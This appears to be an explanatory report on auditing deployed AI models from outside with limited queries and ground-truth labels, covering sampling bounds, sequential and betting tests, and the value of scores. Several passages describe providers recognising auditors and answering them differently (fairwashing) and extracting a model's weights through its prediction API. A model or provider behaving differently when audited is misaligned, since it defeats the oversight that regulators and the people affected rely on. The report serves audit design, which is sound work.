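# Auditing a deployed AI model with few queries and few labels

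## What an outside auditor can ask and see

Banks, employers, hospitals and social networks use machine-learning models to make or prepare decisions about people. An audit independently checks whether such a model meets a stated expectation, such as making few mistakes or treating men and women alike. Many auditors work outside the company that runs the model. They can send it inputs and read its outputs, but they cannot see its weights (the numbers set during training), its code or its training data. Computer scientists call this black-box access. Some auditors obtain more, such as internal documents, but black-box access is the usual starting point.

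The provider is the company or platform that runs the model. A query is an input the auditor sends, and the answer is the decision, score or text the model returns. The query budget is the largest number of queries the auditor can send, whether money, time, a contract or a technical limit sets it. The audited property is the number the auditor wants to learn, such as an error rate.

The rest of this report uses two examples. In the first, a lender uses a model that takes a personal loan application and returns a one-word decision to approve or refuse it. A regulator suspects that the model favours men and can send it 1,000 queries. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) also uses a lending company to pose the auditing problem, and *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,000 calls as an example budget. In the second, people ask a chat model questions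 about their health. The model returns only text, and the auditor wants to know what share of its answers a doctor would call unsafe.

### Two shortages

Suppose the regulator draws 500 men and 500 women at random from a pool of realistic applications, and the model approves 310 of the men and 255 of the women. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions:

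gap = P(approve | man) − P(approve | woman) = 0.62 − 0.51 = 0.11

This is an estimate from a sample, so it has a margin of error. But the regulator could compute it from the model's answers alone, without knowing whether any applicant would have repaid.

An error rate is the probability that the model's decision differs from the right one. To count errors, the auditor needs a ground-truth label for each application, which is a trusted verdict on what the right decision was. The label for a loan may take years to arrive, because the borrower has to repay or default first, and there is never one for a refused applicant because the lender didn't make the loan.

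A model that approved 60% of applicants at random would have a demographic parity gap of zero but would be useless for judging credit. Leaving out the ground truth also makes the gap easier to fake. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls demographic parity the easiest fairness measure for a platform to manipulate, because it depends only on the model's outputs. The auditor also still needs to know which group each applicant belongs to and what population of applicants the gap should describe. Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows the population.

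With the chat model, the auditor is mostly short of labels rather than queries. Sending 1,000 health questions is quick, but a doctor who spent three minutes reading each answer would need 50 hours. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking facts is not enough, since an answer can be factually correct and still reassure a patient who ought to seek care.

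Existing labels can also be wrong. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial services that score posts for hate speech, using labels from public datasets as ground truth. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the posts that were labeled hateful but that the services had not flagged. They judged that between 7% and 12% of these posts, depending on the service, were not hate speech, so the datasets had mislabeled them.

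An audit can be short of model answers, ground-truth labels, or both, and a method that reduces the need for one may not reduce the need for the other. Hartmann and colleagues, for instance, audit the difference between groups in how well a model ranks actual positives above actual negatives. Measuring this difference requires ground truth. Their method reduces the number of queries, but it assumes the auditor already has a label for every item in the pool.

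### Where the vocabulary comes from

Researchers studied learning by asking about chosen cases decades before the audits. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner who tries to identify an unknown set by putting questions to an oracle, an idealised source of correct replies. In a membership query, the learner names one element and the oracle replies yes or no according to whether it belongs to the set. In one of Angluin's examples, the unknown set is all pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second, and a membership query asks whether a particular pair is in it. Each reply carries one bit of information. The regulator is in the same position when it submits a loan application to the model and learns whether the application is approved.

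Angluin contrasts this with a second kind of oracle, which takes no input. Each call returns a randomly drawn element and a label showing whether it belongs to the set. An auditor who queries passively is in a similar position, because the sample is fixed before the first answer arrives. An adaptive auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers. If the lender's model approves an applicant earning $30,000 and refuses an otherwise identical one earning $25,000, an adaptive auditor might next try $27,500. Learning theorists have since worked out when choosing queries this way reduces the number needed.

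An auditor can save queries only if one answer gives information about cases not yet tried. For example, a lender's refusal at an income of $27,500 implies a refusal at $26,000 only if approvals never fall as income rises. Assumptions of this kind define the hypothesis class (Angluin's "hypothesis space"), which is the set of models that the auditor assumes the deployed model belongs to. For the lender, it might be all models that add up weighted features of the application and approve it if the total is above some cut-off. For a large chat model, nobody can write down a class that is both small enough to be useful and certain to contain the deployed model. An auditor can still use a rough class, but the conclusions are then only as reliable as the assumption that the class contains the model.

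How much a single answer contains is a separate matter, and here the standard distinctions come from computer security. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, started from a generous notion of black-box access, in which the model returns a probability for every possible class, as often as anyone asks. They then defined three restrictions that they saw in commercial image classifiers:

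- *Few queries.* A cap on time or money limits the number of inputs. One image filter of the day charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after a free allowance, so a million cost about $2,400.
- *Partial scores.* The model returns scores for its top few classes only, and these may be loose "confidence" figures that do not add up to one.
- *Labels only.* The model returns the names of its top classes, perhaps just one name, with no scores.

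The lender example combines the first and last restrictions, since the regulator gets 1,000 decisions without scores. If the lender also returned a credit score, the regulator would have partial scores and could tell a near miss from a hopeless application. The chat model fits this scheme less well because a paragraph of text holds far more than one bit, though little of it may bear on the audited property. Some chat interfaces also return probabilities for the few most likely next words, which brings them closer to the partial-scores case.

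"Label" in that last setting means a class name that the model returns. Yan and Zhang's "label budget" is likewise the number of answers their auditing algorithm may collect from the company's model. Hartmann and colleagues, however, use "ground-truth labels" for verdicts on what the model should have said. The confusion comes from older learning theory, where whoever replied to a query, possibly a human expert, was right by definition, so the reply and the truth were the same thing. In an audit, the model replies, and the auditor is often trying to find out whether it is right. From here on, "answer" means what the model returns and "ground-truth label" means the outside verdict.

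Angluin noted that when a learning algorithm composes its own cases for an expert to label, some may be hard to produce realistically, such as a simulated X-ray with only the features the algorithm specifies. Auditors have a similar problem. The lender's model will return a decision on an invented applicant as readily as on a real one, but nobody can find out whether an invented applicant would have repaid.

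### What makes queries scarce

Price and speed are the easiest limits to document. *Lost in Moderation* lists the terms of the five services it queried in 2024. The last two columns below are calculated from those terms.

| Service | Rate limit | Price | Time for 1 million queries | Cost for 1 million posts of 300 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 25 per second | free | 11 hours | free |
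| Amazon Comprehend | 20 per second | $0.0001 per 100 characters | 14 hours | $300 |
| Google Natural Language | 10 per second | $0.0005 per 100 characters | 28 hours | $1,500 |
| Azure Content Moderator (paid tier) | 10 per second | $0.40 per 1,000 calls | 28 hours | $400 |
| Perspective | 1 per second | free | 12 days | free |

Even the slowest service could answer 1,000 queries in 17 minutes, but the audit needed more than five million. Many of these came from SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a score by sending the same post repeatedly with different words masked. This took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and the Microsoft service, and the cost of queries still limited the sample.

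The choice of method can affect the cost of an audit more than the price per query does. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) tests whether a model still depends on a feature that its provider was supposed to remove. On the same 240 test cases, its method takes between 6,240 and 31,200 queries, while SHAP takes about 2.5 million.

Chat models take longer to query. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives Anthropic's entry-level limit as 50 requests a minute, with an output cap that starts at 8,000 tokens (word fragments) a minute. Under the lowest cap, an auditor who used all 50 requests would have an average of 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words, for each answer, so one who wants full-length replies will reach the token cap before the request limit.

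A single answer may also be unreliable. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had commercial language models rank ten candidate solutions, then sent the identical request again the next day. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required in advance. In a follow-up, agreement was almost the same for repeats a day apart (0.800) as for repeats on the same day (0.805), which suggests noise in the service rather than a change of model overnight. Ranking ten near-equal candidates is a harsh test, and answers to a yes-or-no question might well be more stable. Still, an auditor who asks each question five times to average out the noise can ask only 200 questions with 1,000 queries.

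A provider's terms of service may also restrict auditing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine model providers restrict benchmarking in their terms. Only Cohere does so by name. The other five have clauses against competing products that could plausibly cover it. A regulator or a university group is hardly a competitor, so six is probably the most that would object in practice. Uncertainty can still deter people. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Yong and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers fear account suspension or legal action for testing models in good faith. The rules also vary considerably between companies, according to a comparison of five large providers in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026). Access programmes for researchers ease the problem temporarily. Those reviewed in *Who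 Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) all end when a project finishes or a fixed amount of credit runs out, and researchers must then apply again.

Consumer products also have technical barriers. Gorijavolu and colleagues tried to test health chatbots under the conditions in which patients use them, and ran into bot detection, CAPTCHA puzzles and rate limits. The programming interface (API), through which other software reaches the model, is easier to automate but may lack the consumer product's account memory, location signals and safety filters. An auditor may therefore have to choose between sending many queries to the API and sending a few to the consumer product.

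Privacy law limits the test data an auditor can use. Realistic loan applications usually describe real people, and the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing more personal data than their purpose requires. Hartmann and colleagues give this as one reason to keep audits small.

The last constraint is the risk that the provider will recognise the auditor. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, regulators must usually announce an audit in advance, which gives the provider a chance to answer the auditor differently from everyone else. Some European audits run through a dedicated interface, so the provider knows who is asking from the first query. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2024 European elections, when researchers found that TikTok's official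 interface and its public one gave significantly different results. Such a discrepancy doesn't prove intent, but it shows why an auditor might choose a few hundred queries that look like ordinary traffic over 100,000 that stand out.

### Four things an auditor may want

The first is to *estimate* the audited property as a number with a margin of error. The regulator's 11-point gap is an estimate.

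To *certify* is to vouch that the model meets a standard. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the regulator applied that rule, the lender would narrowly pass, since 51 divided by 62 is 0.82. Because the result is so close to the threshold, the certificate is reliable only if the margin of error is small enough. Yan and Zhang also require the estimate to stay accurate even if the company later switches to a different model that gives the same answers to the audit's queries.

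An auditor may also need to *detect a change*, because different models can be served under the same name over time. Abraham and Bucknall traced one name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An audit from last year may therefore describe a model that is no longer served under that name.

Finally, an auditor may *search* for failures, which is called red teaming. For the chat model, this means writing questions that seem likely to draw out dangerous advice. If 30 out of 1,000 such questions produce an unsafe answer, the auditor has 30 faults to report but doesn't know how often ordinary patients meet them. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary questions would let the auditor estimate that rate, but it might well miss all 30 faults.

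## Estimating a rate from random queries

The simplest way to estimate an approval rate or an error rate is to draw inputs at random from the population of interest, send them to the model and count the approvals or errors. The margin of error depends on the number of draws and not on how the model works, so the auditor needs no hypothesis class, and a short scorecard takes as many queries to measure as a large chat model. Yan and Zhang use random sampling as a baseline for this reason. To improve on it, a method has to reach the same accuracy with fewer queries, which usually requires an assumption about the model.

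Random sampling also works when answers are noisy, because one random reply to one random question is still a fair draw from the replies users receive. An auditor who only wants the average rate should use each query for a new question rather than repeat earlier ones.

### The price of accuracy

The usual guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives for any sum of independent variables that each stay within a fixed range. Score each answer 1 if the model approves the loan (or if a doctor calls the reply unsafe) and 0 otherwise. For m queries, the inequality becomes

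P(|estimate − true rate| ≥ e) ≤ 2 × exp(−2me²)

where e is the largest error the auditor will tolerate. Let d be the acceptable chance of missing by more than that, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most d and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of 5 points at 95% confidence, ln(40) is 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 738 queries. An error of 1 point requires 18,445. The error is squared in the formula, so halving it quadruples the number of queries. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer because d is inside a logarithm. At an error of 5 points, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number only from 738 to 1,060.

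A demographic parity gap involves two rates, and the simplest way to handle both is the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of two things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. The auditor estimates each group's rate to within 2.5 points, with a 2.5% chance of failure for each. That takes ln(80) / (2 × 0.025²), or about 3,506 queries per group. This is more than necessary, because the calculation allows for both estimates to be off by the maximum in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages gives ln(2/d) / e², or 1,476 queries per group.

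Most audits need even fewer queries than this. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible rate, so it doesn't give a smaller margin when the rate is near 0% or 100%, where answers vary less. The normal approximation does, with a margin of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the estimated rate. The normal figures in the table assume rates near 50% unless the row gives another rate.

| Target at 95% confidence | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
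|---|---|---|
| One rate within 5 points | 738 | 385 |
| One rate within 1 point | 18,445 | 9,604 |
| One rate within 1 point, true rate about 2% | 18,445 | 753 |
| Gap between two groups within 5 points | 1,476 per group | 769 per group |

The normal approximation becomes unreliable when one of the two outcomes is rare in the sample. An exact interval, such as the common Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. If a doctor calls 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen health answers unsafe, the exact interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, while the interval from Hoeffding's inequality runs from 0% to 6.3%. If the doctor finds no unsafe answers, the normal interval wrongly shrinks to zero width, while the exact interval still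 includes small rates above zero.

### What 1,000 queries buy

The regulator's 11-point gap (62% of men approved against 51% of women) came from 500 queries per group. Its margin of error is 13.2 points by the union bound, 8.6 by Hoeffding's inequality applied to the difference, and 6.1 by the normal approximation. Only the first margin is larger than the gap, so only the union bound leaves open the possibility that the model does not favour men. The normal approximation is safe with hundreds of approvals and refusals in each group, so the regulator can report a gap between 4.9 and 17.1 points.

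The 1,000 queries show that the model approves men more often, but they are too few to determine whether the lender would pass the four-fifths rule. Women's approval rate is 0.82 times men's, just above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but a normal interval for the ratio (calculated on its logarithm) runs from 0.74 to 0.92.

Drawing 500 men and 500 women is an example of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the pool into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. This guarantees enough cases in each group. To estimate the overall approval rate, the auditor has to weight each stratum's rate by its share of real applicants. If women make up 40% of applicants, the overall rate is 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 51% = 57.6%, rather than the 56.5% in the raw sample.

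Stratifying can also make the estimate of a single overall rate more precise, if the strata have different rates. Suppose half the applicants have good credit files and the model approves 95% of them, while it approves 15% of the other half. A simple random sample of 1,000 estimates the overall rate to within 3.1 percentage points. Sampling 500 from each half estimates it to within 1.8 points, which would take about 2,800 queries with simple random sampling. Stratifying helps because it fixes the number of good files in the sample, which would otherwise vary by chance.

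The auditor needs to know which stratum each person belongs to before sending the query. Suppose the regulator is concerned about a group that makes up 2% of the pool but can identify its members only afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them, and the margin of error on the gap between them and everyone else will be about 22 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring that gap to within 5 points takes about 37,600 queries, compared with 2,952 if the regulator could sample the group separately. Yan and Zhang avoid this problem by assuming that neither group is negligibly small.

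Sometimes the auditor inherits data gathered for another purpose, and its mix of inputs may not match the population's. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by weighting each answer. The weight is the input type's share of the population divided by its probability of being sampled. The correction fails for any type that had no chance of being sampled, and very uneven weights slow the audit down.

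### Why an ordinary test forbids peeking

All these sample sizes assume that the auditor fixes m in advance. A regulator who sees a 20-point gap after 400 queries will want to stop there and skip the other 600, but an ordinary significance test isn't valid if the results determine when to stop.

Even if the model is fair, the measured gap moves above and below zero as answers arrive. An ordinary test sets its threshold so that a fair model's gap has a 5% chance of exceeding it at one chosen moment. Each further look adds another chance of exceeding the threshold, so the false-alarm rate (the chance of flagging a fair model) rises. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a paper on the same problem in medicine, puts the rate for a nominal 5% test at 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found 37.6%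 for a hundred looks. With no limit on the sample, a false alarm becomes certain. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) also tested a seemingly more careful rule, which stops only if a sample-size calculator indicates that the data already suffice. After 10,000 observations, its false-alarm rate was still more than double the nominal level.

### Tests that allow early stopping

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents the classic remedy, the sequential probability ratio test. The test compares two specific rates, for example an acceptable 2% of unsafe answers from the chat model and an unacceptable 5%. The auditor keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and measures how many times more likely the doctor's verdicts so far are at a 5% rate than at a 2% rate.

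1. After an unsafe answer, multiply the ratio by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.
2. After a safe answer, multiply it by 0.95/0.98, about 0.97.
3. If the ratio reaches 16, stop and conclude that the rate is 5%. If it falls to 0.21, stop and conclude that it is 2%. Otherwise get another verdict.

The two limits come from the error rates the auditor will accept. With a false-alarm rate α of 5% and a power of 80% (the chance of flagging a model with the higher unsafe rate), they are 0.80/0.05 and 0.20/0.95. The test clears the model after a run of 51 safe answers and flags it after four unsafe answers in quick succession. By Wald's approximations, it needs about 115 ground-truth labels on average if the true rate is one of the two, while a fixed sample with the same error rates needs about 190. At three minutes a label, the test saves the doctor nearly four hours on average.

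The test works less well when the true rate is neither of the two being compared. If 3.3% of answers are unsafe, the ratio doesn't drift toward either verdict, and both verdicts would misdescribe the model. A run also has no maximum length. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be one reason clinical trials rarely adopted the method, although manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War.

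Wald's auditor also has to commit to a stopping rule beforehand. More recent tests are "anytime-valid", which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains as allowing the statistician to stop at any moment, including one that nobody planned. Chugg and colleagues build one for fairness audits out of a betting game. In the lending example it goes like this:

1. A sceptic who doubts that the model is fair starts with $1.
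2. Before each round the sceptic picks a stake between −1 and 1, using only the answers from earlier rounds.
3. The auditor submits one randomly drawn man and one randomly drawn woman.
4. The sceptic's wealth is multiplied by 1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result), where an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, which is $20 for a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor stops and declares the model unfair.

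With a stake of 0.2, the wealth rises by 20% when the model approves only the man in a pair and falls by 20% when it approves only the woman. It stays the same when both get the same decision. If the model approves men and women at equal rates, these gains and losses balance on average, whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, even over an unlimited number of rounds, so the auditor can check the wealth after every pair.

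If the true approval rates are 62% and 51%, a constant stake of 0.2 makes the wealth grow by about 1.2% per pair and reach $20 after roughly 250 pairs, or 500 queries. A real audit would probably take longer, because the sceptic has to learn a good stake during the audit. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts the stake at zero and raises it as a gap appears. They compared this method with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches, using credit, census and insurance data. Batch tests without a correction for repetition occasionally finished sooner than betting, but only with false-alarm rates above about 50%. Corrected batch tests were nearly always slower.

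If the auditor's budget runs out, their procedure lets the auditor draw a random number between 0 and 1, multiply it by 20, and declare the model unfair if the sceptic's wealth is at least that large. With a final wealth of $8, the auditor would have a 40% chance of declaring the model unfair. This step is statistically sound but odd, and a regulator would probably struggle to defend it in court. It can be used only once.

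To get an estimate with a margin of error, the auditor can bet against every candidate value at once. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) places two bets for each candidate, one that the true value is higher and one that it is lower, and rules the candidate out when either bet's wealth reaches 2/α, or $40. The values that remain at each moment form a confidence sequence, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value throughout the audit, so the auditor can stop as soon as it is narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) takes the desired width as input instead of a sample size.

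A confidence sequence lets an auditor stop at any time, but at any given sample size it is generally wider than an interval designed for that size alone. The anytime-valid tests in the *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulation gave false alarms about 2% of the time when 5% was allowed, and leaving that allowance unused reduces their power. A regulator who will check the results only after 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 queries can do better with a group-sequential design, which fixes the schedule of looks in advance and sets a stricter threshold to account for them.

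An auditor who is free to stop at any time still can't choose which cases to test when estimating a rate. The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor pursue the kinds of input where the model seems weak, and sometimes reaches a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But it tests whether the model falls below a standard on any sizeable group of inputs, and doesn't estimate the model's average performance.

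### Close to the threshold

Regulators usually compare a gap with a tolerance rather than with zero. Let D be the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. When approval rates are near 50%, an audit with a fixed sample size needs about 4/D² queries per group to achieve 80% power with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Distance from the tolerance | Queries per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 800 |
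| 5 points | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 80,000 |

With 500 men and 500 women, the regulator can reliably judge only models that are about 9 points or more from the tolerance. It can't quite conclude that the lender's 11-point gap exceeds a 5-point tolerance, because the interval starts at 4.9. The four-fifths rule can require far more queries. If the true rates are 62% and 51%, the regulator would need about 16,000 per group to show with 80% power that the ratio exceeds 0.8.

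A sequential test still has this problem. Chugg and colleagues handle a tolerance by subtracting it from the difference in each bet, and their upper bound on the expected stopping time grows as 1/D², apart from a logarithmic factor. They also cite a lower bound of the same order for a test against zero, so a better betting strategy could save few queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) shows the effect with a 5-point tolerance and a budget of 4,000 queries. From yes-or-no decisions alone, the test needed about 200 queries on average to fail two models with demographic parity gaps of 17 points. The same two models had gaps of about 8 points among people who deserved a favourable decision, and on that measure 70% to 80% of the audits ended without a verdict.

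Auditing a model that is exactly at the tolerance can use up any query budget. A practical solution is for the regulator to set a band around the tolerance in advance, say from 3 to 7 points, and accept "too close to call" as an outcome inside it. This limits the number of queries needed, but choosing the band's width is both a legal and a statistical decision.

The legal standard can also change. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) describes a US rule, effective from July 2026, that removed liability for unintentional disparities from the federal regulation on equal credit. Lenders can still be liable for such disparities in mortgages under a separate housing law, and state laws are unchanged, but personal loans like those in the example are among the products most affected. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*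 (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the change in October. The employment guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule may also be withdrawn. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* reports that the employment commission submitted a rule for review the same month that withdraws the guidelines' interpretive parts.

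### What the sample does not cover

The guarantee applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the inputs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues, for example, limit their verdicts to the fixed pool of cases they sampled. If a tenth of the chat model's real traffic consists of questions unlike any in the auditor's pool, a measured unsafe rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.8%, because the model might answer all of those questions unsafely. An average can also hide a concentrated fault within the pool. A 2% rate could come from scattered mistakes or from the model failing every patient in a group that sends 2% of the questions.

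The guarantee also covers only the model version that answered the queries. If the provider updates the model halfway through the audit, the estimate averages the rates of two versions and may not match either. An update after the audit can change the rate by any amount. For this reason, Chugg and colleagues keep running their betting test on new answers. The test will eventually flag a gap that opens and stays open, but it may miss one that closes after a few weeks.

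## How much each answer reveals

After n yes-or-no answers, an auditor has seen one of at most 2ⁿ possible sequences. Models that produce the same sequence look identical, so n answers can tell apart at most 2ⁿ models. Picking one model out of a million therefore takes at least 20 answers, because 19 can tell apart at most 524,288. This limit also applies to adaptive queries, which are chosen based on earlier answers. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) proves that a randomised method with at least a 75% chance of success lowers the minimum by at most one query.

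Suppose the lender's application form had only ten yes-or-no fields. There would be 1,024 different applications and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of deciding them. Since 1,000 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, they could not identify the lender's rule unless the regulator had a hypothesis class that excluded most of the possibilities.

Some classes of models take far more queries to audit than the minimum. If each of a million models refuses a different applicant and approves everyone else, each approval rules out only one model, so the auditor may need 999,999 queries.

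An auditor rarely has to identify the model, though. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) points out that an audit can stop as soon as all the models consistent with the answers so far agree on the audited property. The counting bound for such an audit can be very low. For example, the lender's gap could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. Placing it in one of twenty 10-point bands takes at least five answers by counting, while random sampling needs about 1,500 for similar precision. Most of those extra answers are needed because of sampling error, which the bound ignores.

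Yadav and colleagues also require the property to be "testable", meaning that two models that give identical answers to every input must have the same value of it. Whether the lender had permission to use its training data is not testable, so no number of queries can settle it.

### What a score adds

If an answer can take r values, n answers can distinguish up to rⁿ models. A credit score between 300 and 850 has 551 possible values, so three scores could in principle pick one model out of a million. A text reply can carry more information, up to about 1,660 bits for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, though few of those bits may concern safety.

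For some kinds of model, scores save a great many queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models from the outside by solving equations. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability p, so each score gives one linear equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries will almost always determine them. A regulator could copy a lender's 20-feature model with 21 queries, run the copy on the whole pool of applications and compute any gap it wanted. When the model returned only class names, attacks on some model types needed up to 100 times as many queries. Solving for the unknowns also requires precise scores and the right model type. Decision trees needed a different attack, which took 1,150 queries to copy a tree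 trained on German credit data.

### Testing scores instead of decisions

An auditor who does not know the model type can still use scores as finer measurements. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested how many queries this saves. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using a 2018 census survey of California (ACS) and an older benchmark called Adult. They then audited the networks for gaps between men and women.

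Each audit weighed two hypotheses, that the gap is at most 5 points and that it is larger. Wald's test needs one specific rate for each hypothesis, so they used a generalised likelihood ratio, which lets each hypothesis use the rates that suit it best. For the lender, it would work like this after each answer:

1. Find the pair of approval rates more than 5 points apart that best fits the answers so far. If the observed gap is above 5 points, these are the observed rates.
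2. Find the best-fitting pair at most 5 points apart.
3. Divide the first pair's likelihood by the second's and take the logarithm. At 2.77, stop and fail the model. At −1.56, stop and pass it. Otherwise send another query.

The limits are the logarithms of 16 and 0.21, as in Wald's test, but here they do not guarantee the 5% and 20% error rates. If the lender's observed rates stayed at 62% and 51%, the best-fitting pair within the tolerance would be about 59% and 54%. The statistic would be about 1.8 after 500 men and 500 women, and would reach the upper limit of 2.77 after about 750 of each.

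Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran the test with three kinds of answer: yes-or-no decisions, scores from 0 to 1, and logits, which are the unbounded numbers that the network converts to scores. For scores and logits, the test compares the groups' averages and assumes that the values are normally distributed. The first four rows of the table concern the demographic parity gap, which they call statistical parity. The other four concern equal opportunity, which compares favourable decisions only among people who really earned more than $50,000 and so requires ground-truth labels. Each figure is an average over 20 audits of up to 4,000 queries each, including audits that ended without a verdict.

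| Model | True gap (points) | Queries: decisions | Queries: scores | Queries: logits | No verdict (decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, ACS, larger network | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 | 25% |
| Parity, ACS, smaller network | 8.9 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 | 30% |
| Parity, Adult, larger network | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 | 0% |
| Parity, Adult, smaller network | 17.1 | 215 | 114 | 75 | 0% |
| Opportunity, ACS, larger network | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329* | 30% |
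| Opportunity, ACS, smaller network | 0.9 | 1,257 | 550 | 2,829* | 0% |
| Opportunity, Adult, larger network | 7.5 | 2,751* | 2,757* | 2,512* | 80% |
| Opportunity, Adult, smaller network | 8.2 | 2,492* | 3,045* | 2,717* | 70% |

\* Inconclusive overall.

For statistical parity, logits cut the number of queries by about 60% to 70%. Scores cut it roughly in half on Adult but made no clear difference on ACS, where the number varied by well over 1,000 between individual audits. For equal opportunity, audits on ACS reached a verdict fastest with scores and mostly reached none with logits. On Adult, no kind of answer was reliably enough to reach a verdict.

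However, the Adult results for equal opportunity exaggerate the difficulty. The pool held only 3,362 people who earned more than $50,000, and any audit that ended without a verdict had queried all of them. By then the auditor knew the pool's gap exactly, but the test still allowed for sampling error because it treats the cases as draws from an unlimited population. A comparison method that just measured the gap after 3,362 queries was right every time because it had also queried everyone in that group.

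A more basic problem is that the score and logit tests measure a proxy for the lender's decisions. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores above 0.50. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the average scores differ by 2 points while the approval rates differ by 100. If every man scores 0.90 and every woman 0.60, the average scores differ by 30 points but everyone gets a loan. Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the proxy tests as proof that the decisions comply.

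The tolerance doesn't convert directly to logits either. Raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, so no single gap in logits corresponds to 5 points. The auditor has to choose a separate tolerance for logits, and part of any saving in queries may come from that choice.

For chat models, the counterpart to a score is the probability the model assigns to a token. When a model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends recording the probability of the correct option instead of sampling an answer, which removes the randomness of sampling. But providers have been withdrawing access to these probabilities. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal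 at most the probability of the token the model returned. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why the probabilities had disappeared and was told that Gemini 3 models no longer return them. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message saying that they are not available for reasoning models, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1.

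Token probabilities can be poor proxies too. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities were a very poor guide to the answers that chat-tuned models then wrote, especially where a model was likely to refuse. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) tested older language models and found that bias scores based on token probabilities explained at most a third of the variation in scores from a different bias test. For the health questions, there is no obvious token to check, because a long reply can become unsafe at any point.

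### Explanations

Some providers explain each decision. Yadav and colleagues asked how much these explanations help an auditor check whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as the applicant's sex. A model is sensitive if changing that feature alone would change the decision for at least one applicant. Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of applications that differ only in sex. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, 300 pairs (600 queries) give a 95% chance of finding one.

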